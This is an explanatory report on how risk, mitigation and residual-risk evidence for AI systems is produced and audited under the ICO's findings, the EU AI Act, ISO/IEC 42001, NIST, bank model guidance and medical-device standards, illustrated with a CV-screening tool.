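# Compliance evidence for AI systems: how risk, mitigation and residual-risk reports are made, audited and compared with outcomes

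## What is compliance evidence for an AI system?

Compliance evidence for an AI system is the documents, test results and other records that an organisation uses to show outsiders that the system meets the requirements of a law, standard or contract. It usually covers what could go wrong, what the organisation did about it and how much risk remains. Some of it comes from the company that built the system and some from the company that uses it.

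The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how a CV-screening tool works in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The software searches each application for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives it a score. An applicant who scores below a threshold may be rejected before a recruiter has seen the application. Suppose a regulator asks both the employer and the tool's supplier to show that the tool is safe to use.

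The ICO did something close to this in 2025, when it wrote to 37 employers that it thought were likely to be using such tools. The exercise, reported in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), was voluntary and was not an audit. According to the *Introduction* to the findings, the employers sent privacy notices, records of how they process personal data, equality and security assessments, and data protection impact assessments (the written risk assessments that the law requires before processing likely to put people at high risk). Some also demonstrated their tools. Most employers believed that the software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded from this material that 16 of the 37 were probably letting the software decide.

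### What the employer and the supplier could hand over

A policy is the easiest evidence for the employer to send. It might require a hiring manager to review every score before rejecting anyone. The policy shows that someone with authority made this rule, and the regulator can hold the employer to it, but it doesn't show what managers do when they are busy.

Either company could also send a risk register, a table listing what might go wrong, the estimated likelihood and severity of each problem, and who is dealing with it. An entry on career breaks, for example, shows that someone considered that risk, but not that the list is complete or the estimates are sound. Registers also go out of date. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) complain that most teams write their registers and reports separately from the code that trains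 the model, so that when an auditor asks for proof "the evidence is six months old". Their claim is plausible, but it deserves some caution because they are proposing software to fix the problem.

Test results are more direct evidence about the tool itself. The ICO audited suppliers of recruitment software between August 2023 and May 2024 and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Many of the suppliers checked for bias with the "four-fifths rule", which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails. A pass means that the rates were close for those groups in that sample, but not that the scores are relevant to the job, since choosing candidates at random would, on average, pass too. Accuracy needs a separate test, and one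 supplier had launched its tool without a formal one, satisfied that it was "at least better than random". The ICO could accept that for rough grades in a narrow area if recruiters knew the grades were rough, but usually not for a tool that rejects people without human involvement.

The data behind a test matter as much as the result. Several suppliers guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used those guesses to measure bias. They generally could not show that the guesses were reliable enough for this purpose. Another supplier relied on an outside tester that used only artificial data.

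Logs, the records a system writes automatically as it runs, can show what score each CV got, and who clicked "reject" and when. Timestamps can show that someone who rejected forty candidates in one minute had little time to read their CVs. But a log of clicks cannot show that a manager who spent five minutes on a page was considering the candidate.

Finally, the supplier might produce a certificate, meaning that an outside body examined something and found that it conformed to a standard. How much this shows depends on what the body examined. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues consider certification to it the strongest sign of due diligence available, but they think it covers the organisation's governance and leaves out technical evidence about a particular system. A supplier can therefore hold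 a genuine certificate even if nobody has checked how its tool treats a two-year gap in a CV.

### The vocabulary, applied to the CV tool

Most of the terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, has the usual definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the CV tool, one hazard is that the model treats a gap in employment as a sign of a weak candidate. The harm occurs when an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent loses an interview she should have had.

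Risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how many applicants have gaps, how often the model marks them down, and how likely somebody is to notice in time. A control, or mitigation, is a measure meant to reduce the risk. For example, the supplier could remove employment dates before scoring, or the employer could have a recruiter read every low-scoring CV. Either control can fail, because the model may infer the gap from other wording and the recruiter may skim. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

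The supplier in this example is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its work. An employer that builds a screening tool for itself is both. The division matters for evidence because neither company sees everything. The supplier does not watch the hiring managers, and the employer rarely knows what data went into the model. Each can also blame the other. The ICO found that some suppliers had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts.

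Two of these words need care when they are applied to hiring instead of machinery. The ISO/IEC guide defines "harm" as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, which hardly covers a lost interview. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard for AI, *AI Risk Management* (2026), extends the product-safety method to fundamental rights. It also excludes risks to the organisation itself. A fine or bad publicity may belong in the employer's corporate risk register, but it is separate from the risk to applicants.

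Members of the public often take the other word, "safe", to mean protected from every hazard. The ISO/IEC guide treats this as a misunderstanding and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. So the regulator in the example is asking whether the residual risk is low enough, and someone must already have decided how low that is. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for this but doesn't specify an acceptable level.

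### A procedure, its use and its results

People can easily confuse three claims that each need their own proof: that a procedure exists, that people followed it, and that the system causes little harm.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows that a procedure can exist without being followed. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The training material is sound evidence that a procedure exists, and an employer that submitted only that material would appear well run. But the ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The ICO often saw signs of the same habit among the employers it contacted, and they could not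 consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on the scores.

Employers buy these tools largely to avoid reading every application themselves. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours.

A procedure shows what an organisation intended, but evidence that people followed it has to come from the work itself, such as a sample of rejected applications with the reviewer's reasons or a count of how often reviewers overruled the score. Auditors use the term operating effectiveness for whether a control worked in practice over a period. The CEN-CENELEC draft makes a similar distinction, defining a procedure as a specified way of carrying out an activity, whether or not anyone has written it down, and a record as a document that states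 results or gives evidence that an activity took place.

Evidence about harm is scarcer. In another case, from the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, an employer used a chat-based assessment with the same traffic-light scores. A red score did not necessarily rule a candidate out, but there was no sign that the employer periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often a human reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. Tracking this would at least have shown whether reviewers ever disagreed with the software. The employer still would not have known how many rejected applicants could have done the job well, because it never sees them at work. To find out, it would have to take some low scorers forward anyway and see how they did. The ICO looked at organisational processes rather than outcomes, so it too describes potential harms but no actual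 ones.

Strong evidence for one of these claims may be only weak evidence for the next. Suppose every manager reads every CV, writes down reasons and signs the form, but the managers distrust career breaks as much as the scoring formula penalises them. The procedure exists and the records prove that everyone followed it, but the applicant who took a career break to care for her parent still gets no interview.

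### Who reads the evidence

The same file can pass through several hands, and the readers want different things from it.

| Reader | What the reader decides |
|---|---|
| Internal audit (staff who check their own organisation's controls) | Whether to tell senior management that a control is failing |
| Customers, such as an employer choosing a tool | Whether to buy, and on what terms |
| Certification bodies | Whether to grant, keep or withdraw a certificate |
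| Regulators | Whether to give advice, order changes or impose a penalty |
| Courts | Whether someone broke the law or owes compensation |
| The public, including applicants | Whether to trust the system, complain or contest a decision |

Customers have more leverage over suppliers than they tend to use. The ICO advises recruiters to ask suppliers for test results and for proof that the suppliers acted on any problems. Alongside its audits, it published a list of questions to help buyers get clear assurances (ICO, 2024). Many employers in the later exercise did report asking about bias tests before they bought.

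Regulators often ask for more evidence. The supplier audits produced 296 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. All 16 employers that the ICO judged to be making automated decisions agreed to act on its advice, and it has asked them for further information showing that they did. The AI Act will bring heavier duties for high-risk systems, though an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026).

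A court usually reads the file after something has gone wrong. An auditor would take the line about career breaks in the risk register as a sign of diligence, but in court the same line may help a claimant show that the company knew about the problem and did nothing about it.

Job applicants see the least of this evidence. One supplier's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, but the ICO found that those policies referred them back to the supplier's.

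### Missiles and ledgers

Compliance evidence for AI systems has two origins. One is safety engineering, which supplied hazard analysis and the concept of residual risk, and where much of the early work concerned missiles. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) recounts that in the 1950s each designer on the American Atlas and Titan programmes was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos. The air force had typically blamed accidents on pilots, but the missiles had no pilots, and investigators traced a large share of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management.

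The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. Its engineers used fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and trace back the combinations of events that could cause it. Safety engineers also learned to document each hazard and how it was resolved, which left an audit trail. A US military standard grew out of this work. One version, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2016), requires a programme to report each system's residual risk to the appropriate authority and have that authority accept it. A residual-risk report on an AI system has the same basic form.

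Leveson doubts that the older techniques suit software. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because of how its leg sensors interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines, although every component worked as specified. She argues that in most accidents involving software, the software does exactly what its designers intended. A CV tool that penalises career breaks may also meet its specification, in which case a search for malfunctions would not find the problem.

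Controls, sampling and the auditor's opinion come from financial auditing. Maltby and Chandler, in *Auditing*, describe the audit of a medieval English manor. A local official swore that his accounts were true, and the auditors then checked the corn, livestock and cash and charged him for anything missing. Parliament made audits compulsory for joint-stock companies in 1844, voluntary in 1856 and compulsory again in 1900. Until 1947, the auditor did not have to be a qualified accountant.

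During the twentieth century auditors put more weight on a company's internal controls, such as the division of duties between staff, and on giving an opinion about whether the accounts were fair. They also tested samples instead of every entry. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whose work Maltby and Chandler discuss, disputes an older history that presents these changes as steady technical progress. Auditors had been testing selectively for about thirty years before textbooks supplied a scientific rationale in the 1930s, and he thinks the theory served to justify a habit that already saved money.

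Auditors and the people who rely on them have never fully agreed on what an audit is for. Victorian accountants argued over whether they had to look for fraud, and the question has never really been settled. In 1938, the American drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported large stocks of goods that did not exist, and its auditors had accepted the paperwork. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the audit and the profession's methods, and reported in December 1940 (SEC Historical Society, *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*). Auditors also face a potential conflict of interest, because shareholders depend on them but managers normally hire them. An AI provider that pays for its own certificate puts the certifier in much the same position.

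LSE, the London university where Power is a professor, credits him with being the first to identify the "audit explosion", the spread of auditing from company accounts into a general means of governing organisations. He objects that audited organisations start to produce whatever an auditor can measure, whether or not it is suitable. Maltby and Chandler think he can be challenged on the history, at least for the public sector, because the English royal treasury had audits in the twelfth century. But his worry readily applies to hiring software, since a supplier can compute a selection ratio in an afternoon but could take years to find out how many good applicants its tool turned away.

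## What must the file on a high-risk AI system contain in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act sets out what a provider must put on file for a "high-risk" system. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of recruitment use. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, when AI is a safety component of the product or is the product itself.

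The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates.

### Risks and data

The provider starts with risk management. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a documented process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after release, and choose its controls. It must eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible before it relies on other controls, or on information and training for deployers. So if the provider could stop the model from using employment dates, a warning to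 employers about career breaks would not be enough. The provider must then judge the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. If it uses the four-fifths rule, for example, it must record the threshold of 0.80 before the test. If the system then scores 0.76, the provider can't lower the threshold to 0.75. An auditor can check the dates. The Act doesn't set a figure and requires only that the threshold suit the system's purpose.

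Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This mostly excludes a hiring manager's own distrust of career breaks, so the provider's file can be complete and still leave out part of why an applicant gets no interview.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the whole Act with the latest changes. In this version, Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases and gaps in the data and state its assumptions about what the data measure. For a CV tool trained on past hiring decisions, the main assumption is that the people hired were the best candidates.

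Some bias tests need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. Several suppliers that the ICO audited had guessed ethnicity from names. A new Article 4a lets providers use real sensitive data, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must record why it needed the data, prevent other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These rules protect applicants, but they may also prevent an outside auditor who can read the bias report from repeating the test.

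### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before releasing the system and to keep the documentation up to date. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for an authority to check. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine items. The right-hand column below shows what the supplier of the CV tool might enter.

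| Item in Annex IV | What the provider must include | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, links to other software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Scores applications for office jobs inside the employer's recruitment software |
| 2. Development | Methods, outside models, design choices, architecture, computing resources, data, oversight needs, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Trained on past applications, with signed reports of each bias test |
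| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures, input data | Scores are less reliable for people with career breaks |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen metrics suit this system | Why the supplier measures selection ratios as well as accuracy |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 system | How the supplier found, reduced and judged the career-break risk |
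| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | Employment dates removed from scoring in version 3 |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied or, if none, how the provider met the requirements | The supplier's own method for testing bias |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the tool meets the Act |
| 9. Monitoring after release | How the provider will evaluate performance in use, including its plan | Selection rates collected from employers every quarter |

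The second item is the longest and contains most of the direct evidence. It requires test logs and "all test reports", which the people responsible must date and sign. A supplier that ran five bias tests therefore can't file only the report on the one its tool passed. The fourth item could be a problem for a supplier that relies on the four-fifths rule alone, because that rule doesn't test accuracy.

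The fifth item is looser, so a provider could describe its risk procedure at length and include little about the results. Article 11 partly prevents this, since the documentation as a whole has to demonstrate compliance, and Article 9 requires a judgement on every hazard. Even so, providers could interpret "detailed description" very differently.

Many providers build their tools on another company's language model and don't know how that company trained it. The Act requires the two companies to have a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt from this duty unless they are general-purpose models. Small and medium-sized firms, and the slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may fill in a simplified form instead of the full documentation. Assessors must accept this form,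 which the Commission has yet to produce.

### Logs, instructions and oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked and notice new risks. The Act gives a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the result. The supplier of a CV-screening tool must decide for itself which events matter, and could leave out how long a reviewer had each application open.

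The employer receives the instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. These instructions must state the tool's purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures. They must also describe performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", so a supplier has some room to leave out figures that an employer would want.

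Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. These duties mainly make oversight possible. A manager using the traffic-light tool in the ICO's case study could still barely look at the red ratings, even if the tool had a clear display and an override button.

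Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and again sets no number. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops. For example, a CV-screening tool that learns from the people it helped to select could reinforce its original mistake.

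### The provider's own organisation

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and staff responsibilities. The European Parliament and Council have extended a simplified version, previously limited to the very smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises.

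Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and the quality records for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for logs in the provider's control, unless other law provides otherwise. If a rejected job applicant brings a claim after a year, the logs of how the tool processed her CV might therefore be gone, even though the provider still has full documentation of how it was meant to work.

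### Most providers assess themselves

The provider must complete a conformity assessment before releasing the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does this assessment itself in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, so no outsider has to read the file at this stage. The provider follows *Annex VI*, checking its quality management system against Article 17, its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and its development process and monitoring against the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database.

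The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. For medical devices and other Annex I products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law and adds the AI requirements to it. If that law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying standards, they may do so only if they also apply standards that cover all the AI requirements.

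Self-assessment spares small suppliers the cost and delay of an outside assessor, and there may not be enough assessors. But a provider judging its own product has an even stronger reason to be lenient than a certifier it pays. The Act allows the Commission to move other Annex III areas to outside assessment, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

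The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. Changes to a learning system don't count if the provider planned them and described them in the original documentation.

### After release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review information about how the system performs in use. The technical documentation must include the provider's plan for this monitoring. Under the amended Act, the Commission will issue guidance with a template for these plans, instead of the binding template originally planned, by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

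When something goes badly wrong, the provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
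| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by a CV tool could qualify. Such discrimination is much harder to notice than a death or a power cut, because one rejection proves little and a pattern appears only if someone compares selection rates. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

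### What the employer has to keep

The deployer's file is much shorter. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool, report serious incidents and keep the logs in its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

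Article 27 also requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants with the CV tool would have to write one, but a supermarket chain would not, even though its applicants face the same risks.

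The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system and how often, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer then notifies the authority of the results. To limit duplication, the deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with the Act, must develop a template questionnaire, including an automated version. The questionnaire should save time, but a deployer could easily fill it in without thinking much about its own applicants.

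### Who sees the file, and what a bad one costs

For most Annex III systems, the first outsider to read the technical documentation will be an official who requested it. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, the data sets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. The AI Office takes their place for many systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, copy records and send a "simple request", which a company may ignore, although any answer must be correct and not misleading.

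Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Employers get the instructions. The public can look up most registered systems in the EU database but cannot see their technical files. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people affected by a system can complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Such an explanation would not give a rejected applicant the bias tests.

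*Article 99* sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that fail in their main duties. The maximum for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority or notified body is €7.5 million or 1%. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, these maximums are €60 million and €20 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the amendment extends this rule to small mid-caps for these fines. For such a firm with a turnover of €10 million, the maximums are €300,000 and €100,000.

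So the Act sets a lighter penalty for a misleading answer about a missing bias test than for the missing test itself. An authority could presumably punish both if it found out. But it normally sees only the files it requests, so a heavier penalty for misleading it might have been wiser.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" leave providers unsure how much is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, authorities assume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), though they can still show that it doesn't. Providers can use other methods, but must explain them under item 7 of Annex IV and persuade the authority that they work.

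CEN-CENELEC published the first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It is meant to help providers comply with Article 17. The standard gives no presumption of conformity unless it is cited in the Official Journal, and CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, mentions no citation. The announcement's claims that EN 18286 is "the first harmonized European standard" for the Act and "changes everything" are therefore too strong. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard concerns the provider's organisation and not a particular tool.

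The standards that deal more directly with the AI system are at an earlier stage. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out in May 2026 for public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on a text before it becomes final. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Drafts can help providers prepare, but following them gives no presumption of conformity either.

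### The postponement

The Annex III duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. The amending law, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the Annex III duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I duties by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The AI requirements for machinery will instead move into the machinery law, also by August 2028.

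The Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements, which they say made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission also cites consultations held throughout 2025 in support of the delay. The timing of EN 18286 supports their case, since without the delay providers would have had only weeks to study even the first standard before the duties began.

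In the explanatory memorandum to its original proposal of April 2021, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates predate the final Act and all of its standards, and the amending law contains no new figure for the extra burden, so they are a weak guide to what a supplier will pay in 2027.

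One argument against the delay is that job applicants have to wait longer for protection. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to hiring tools, but they don't require a supplier to compile an Annex IV file. The new dates are also fixed, so the duties will start even if the remaining standards are late again. The amending law only urges the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

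The delay also has a less obvious drawback because of the rule for older systems. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but tools for private employers have no such deadline. The delay therefore gives suppliers sixteen more months to release tools that may never need a file. The rule could also discourage improvements. A supplier that discovered in 2028 that its older tool penalised career breaks might have to produce the whole file if it redesigned the scoring, and could avoid that work by leaving the tool as it was.

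## What do auditors and regulators ask for under other rules?

A company that makes or uses AI may have to satisfy others besides the EU authorities. A customer may insist on a certificate, a bank answers to its supervisors, and the maker of a medical device often needs clearance before selling it. Governments also set rules for their own use of AI. The required documents differ in who checks them and in what counts as a risk.

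### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, divides the work on risk into risk assessment, impact assessment and risk treatment.

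The organisation writes these documents itself. For the CV tool, the risk assessment would record how likely the model is to penalise career breaks and what would follow if it did, and the impact assessment would cover the consequences for applicants and society. The supplier would then choose its controls, such as removing employment dates, and put them in a treatment plan. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, it must also compare these controls with the list in Annex A of the standard to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. The organisation then lists its controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, a company that only uses bought-in tools could exclude some of the controls on developing models.

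*ISO 42001 Risk Remediation Management Review*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, says the records should include residual risk levels, treatment decisions and the owner of each control. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. An auditor can check that they did, but the standard doesn't set a level of risk at which managers must refuse.

An outside body can then audit the organisation and certify it. A companion standard for these bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (July 2025), has sections on conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, the length of audits, and suspending or withdrawing certificates. But the client normally pays the certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose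 grading auditors' independence from 0, for self-review, to 3, for an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a 2, and they think most outside audits of algorithms are of this kind.

The certificate covers the organisation because the standard sets requirements for management but no pass mark for accuracy or selection ratios. The standard defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so an auditor mainly checks the supplier against its own plans. A company can also limit its management system to one part of the business, so a buyer should check that the certificate includes the team that makes the tool.

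### The NIST framework and Colorado's law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect or certify organisations. It has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and lists the results an organisation should aim for under each. Govern, for example, includes periodic reviews of the risk process, an inventory of AI systems and a safe way of retiring them.

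Untreated risks come under Manage. The organisation chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. It then documents the "negative residual risks" to end users and to organisations further down the supply chain. The framework defines these here as the sum of all unmitigated risks. The CV tool's supplier might write that, without employment dates, the model can still infer a career break from other wording. An employer could use this to decide which rejections to review.

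Applicants are neither end users nor buyers of the tool, so a supplier could follow this wording literally and leave them out. That would be a poor reading, since the framework's discussion of residual risk elsewhere includes affected individuals and communities. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate, and nobody checks the documents unless a customer, contract or law requires it.

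The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will replace the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, on 1 January 2027 and drop its mandatory impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Developers will have to tell deployers about a tool's known risks and limitations, and both will have to keep compliance records for at least three years. The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for another year to comply (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

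### Bank models

American banks had supervisory guidance on their models long before the current AI laws. From 2011, the main text was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

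A bank that uses a model to estimate whether borrowers will repay would list it in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks. Before first use, validators would normally examine the model's assumptions, data and design, and document its limitations. Afterwards the bank would compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. These comparisons give the bank better evidence than most employers have about their CV tools, although the bank also can't see whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

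The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. These experts can work for the bank. The regulators judge validation by its rigour, not by the validators' place in the organisation, which gives small teams some flexibility but makes independence harder to check. Internal audit then examines whether the whole process works, usually without repeating the validation.

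A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, but it should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank also needs to validate models it buys, even though the vendor may not disclose its code or data.

The regulators accept that "material model risk can remain" after sound modelling and rigorous validation. They expect model users to know a model's limitations and supplement its output with other information. The guidance also recommends assessing the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, because they could fail at the same time. It doesn't prescribe a separate residual-risk score or formal acceptance of the remaining risk.

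Its definition of risk is narrower than the AI Act's. "Model risk" means the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it mostly excludes the harm to a reliable borrower whom the model wrongly refuses, unless the mistake also costs the bank money. Other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, have to cover that harm.

The new text also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with limited supervision. It covers other kinds of AI, so it may apply to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to the chatbot that summarises loan applications. The bank must still decide how to control the chatbot. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. They had not yet done so in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance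 SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that banks have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. The objection seems fair, although the regulators had some reason to wait. They wrote the guidance for models that turn data into numerical estimates, and a bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual rate much more easily than it can validate every answer a chatbot might give.

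None of this guidance is binding. A bank that departs from it will not face criticism for that alone, but supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the manufacturer to keep a risk management file that traces each hazard through the analysis, the controls and the evaluation of residual risk. Unlike the other standards and guidance here, it has a specific procedure for weighing a residual risk against a medical benefit.

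Suppose a program moves head scans with suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. If it misses a bleed, that patient may wait longer than without the program, because other scans have moved ahead. The manufacturer first tries to reduce this risk, perhaps by limiting how long any scan can wait, and compares the residual risk with criteria it set in advance. If the residual risk doesn't meet those criteria and further controls are not practicable, the manufacturer may gather data and literature to show that the benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device.

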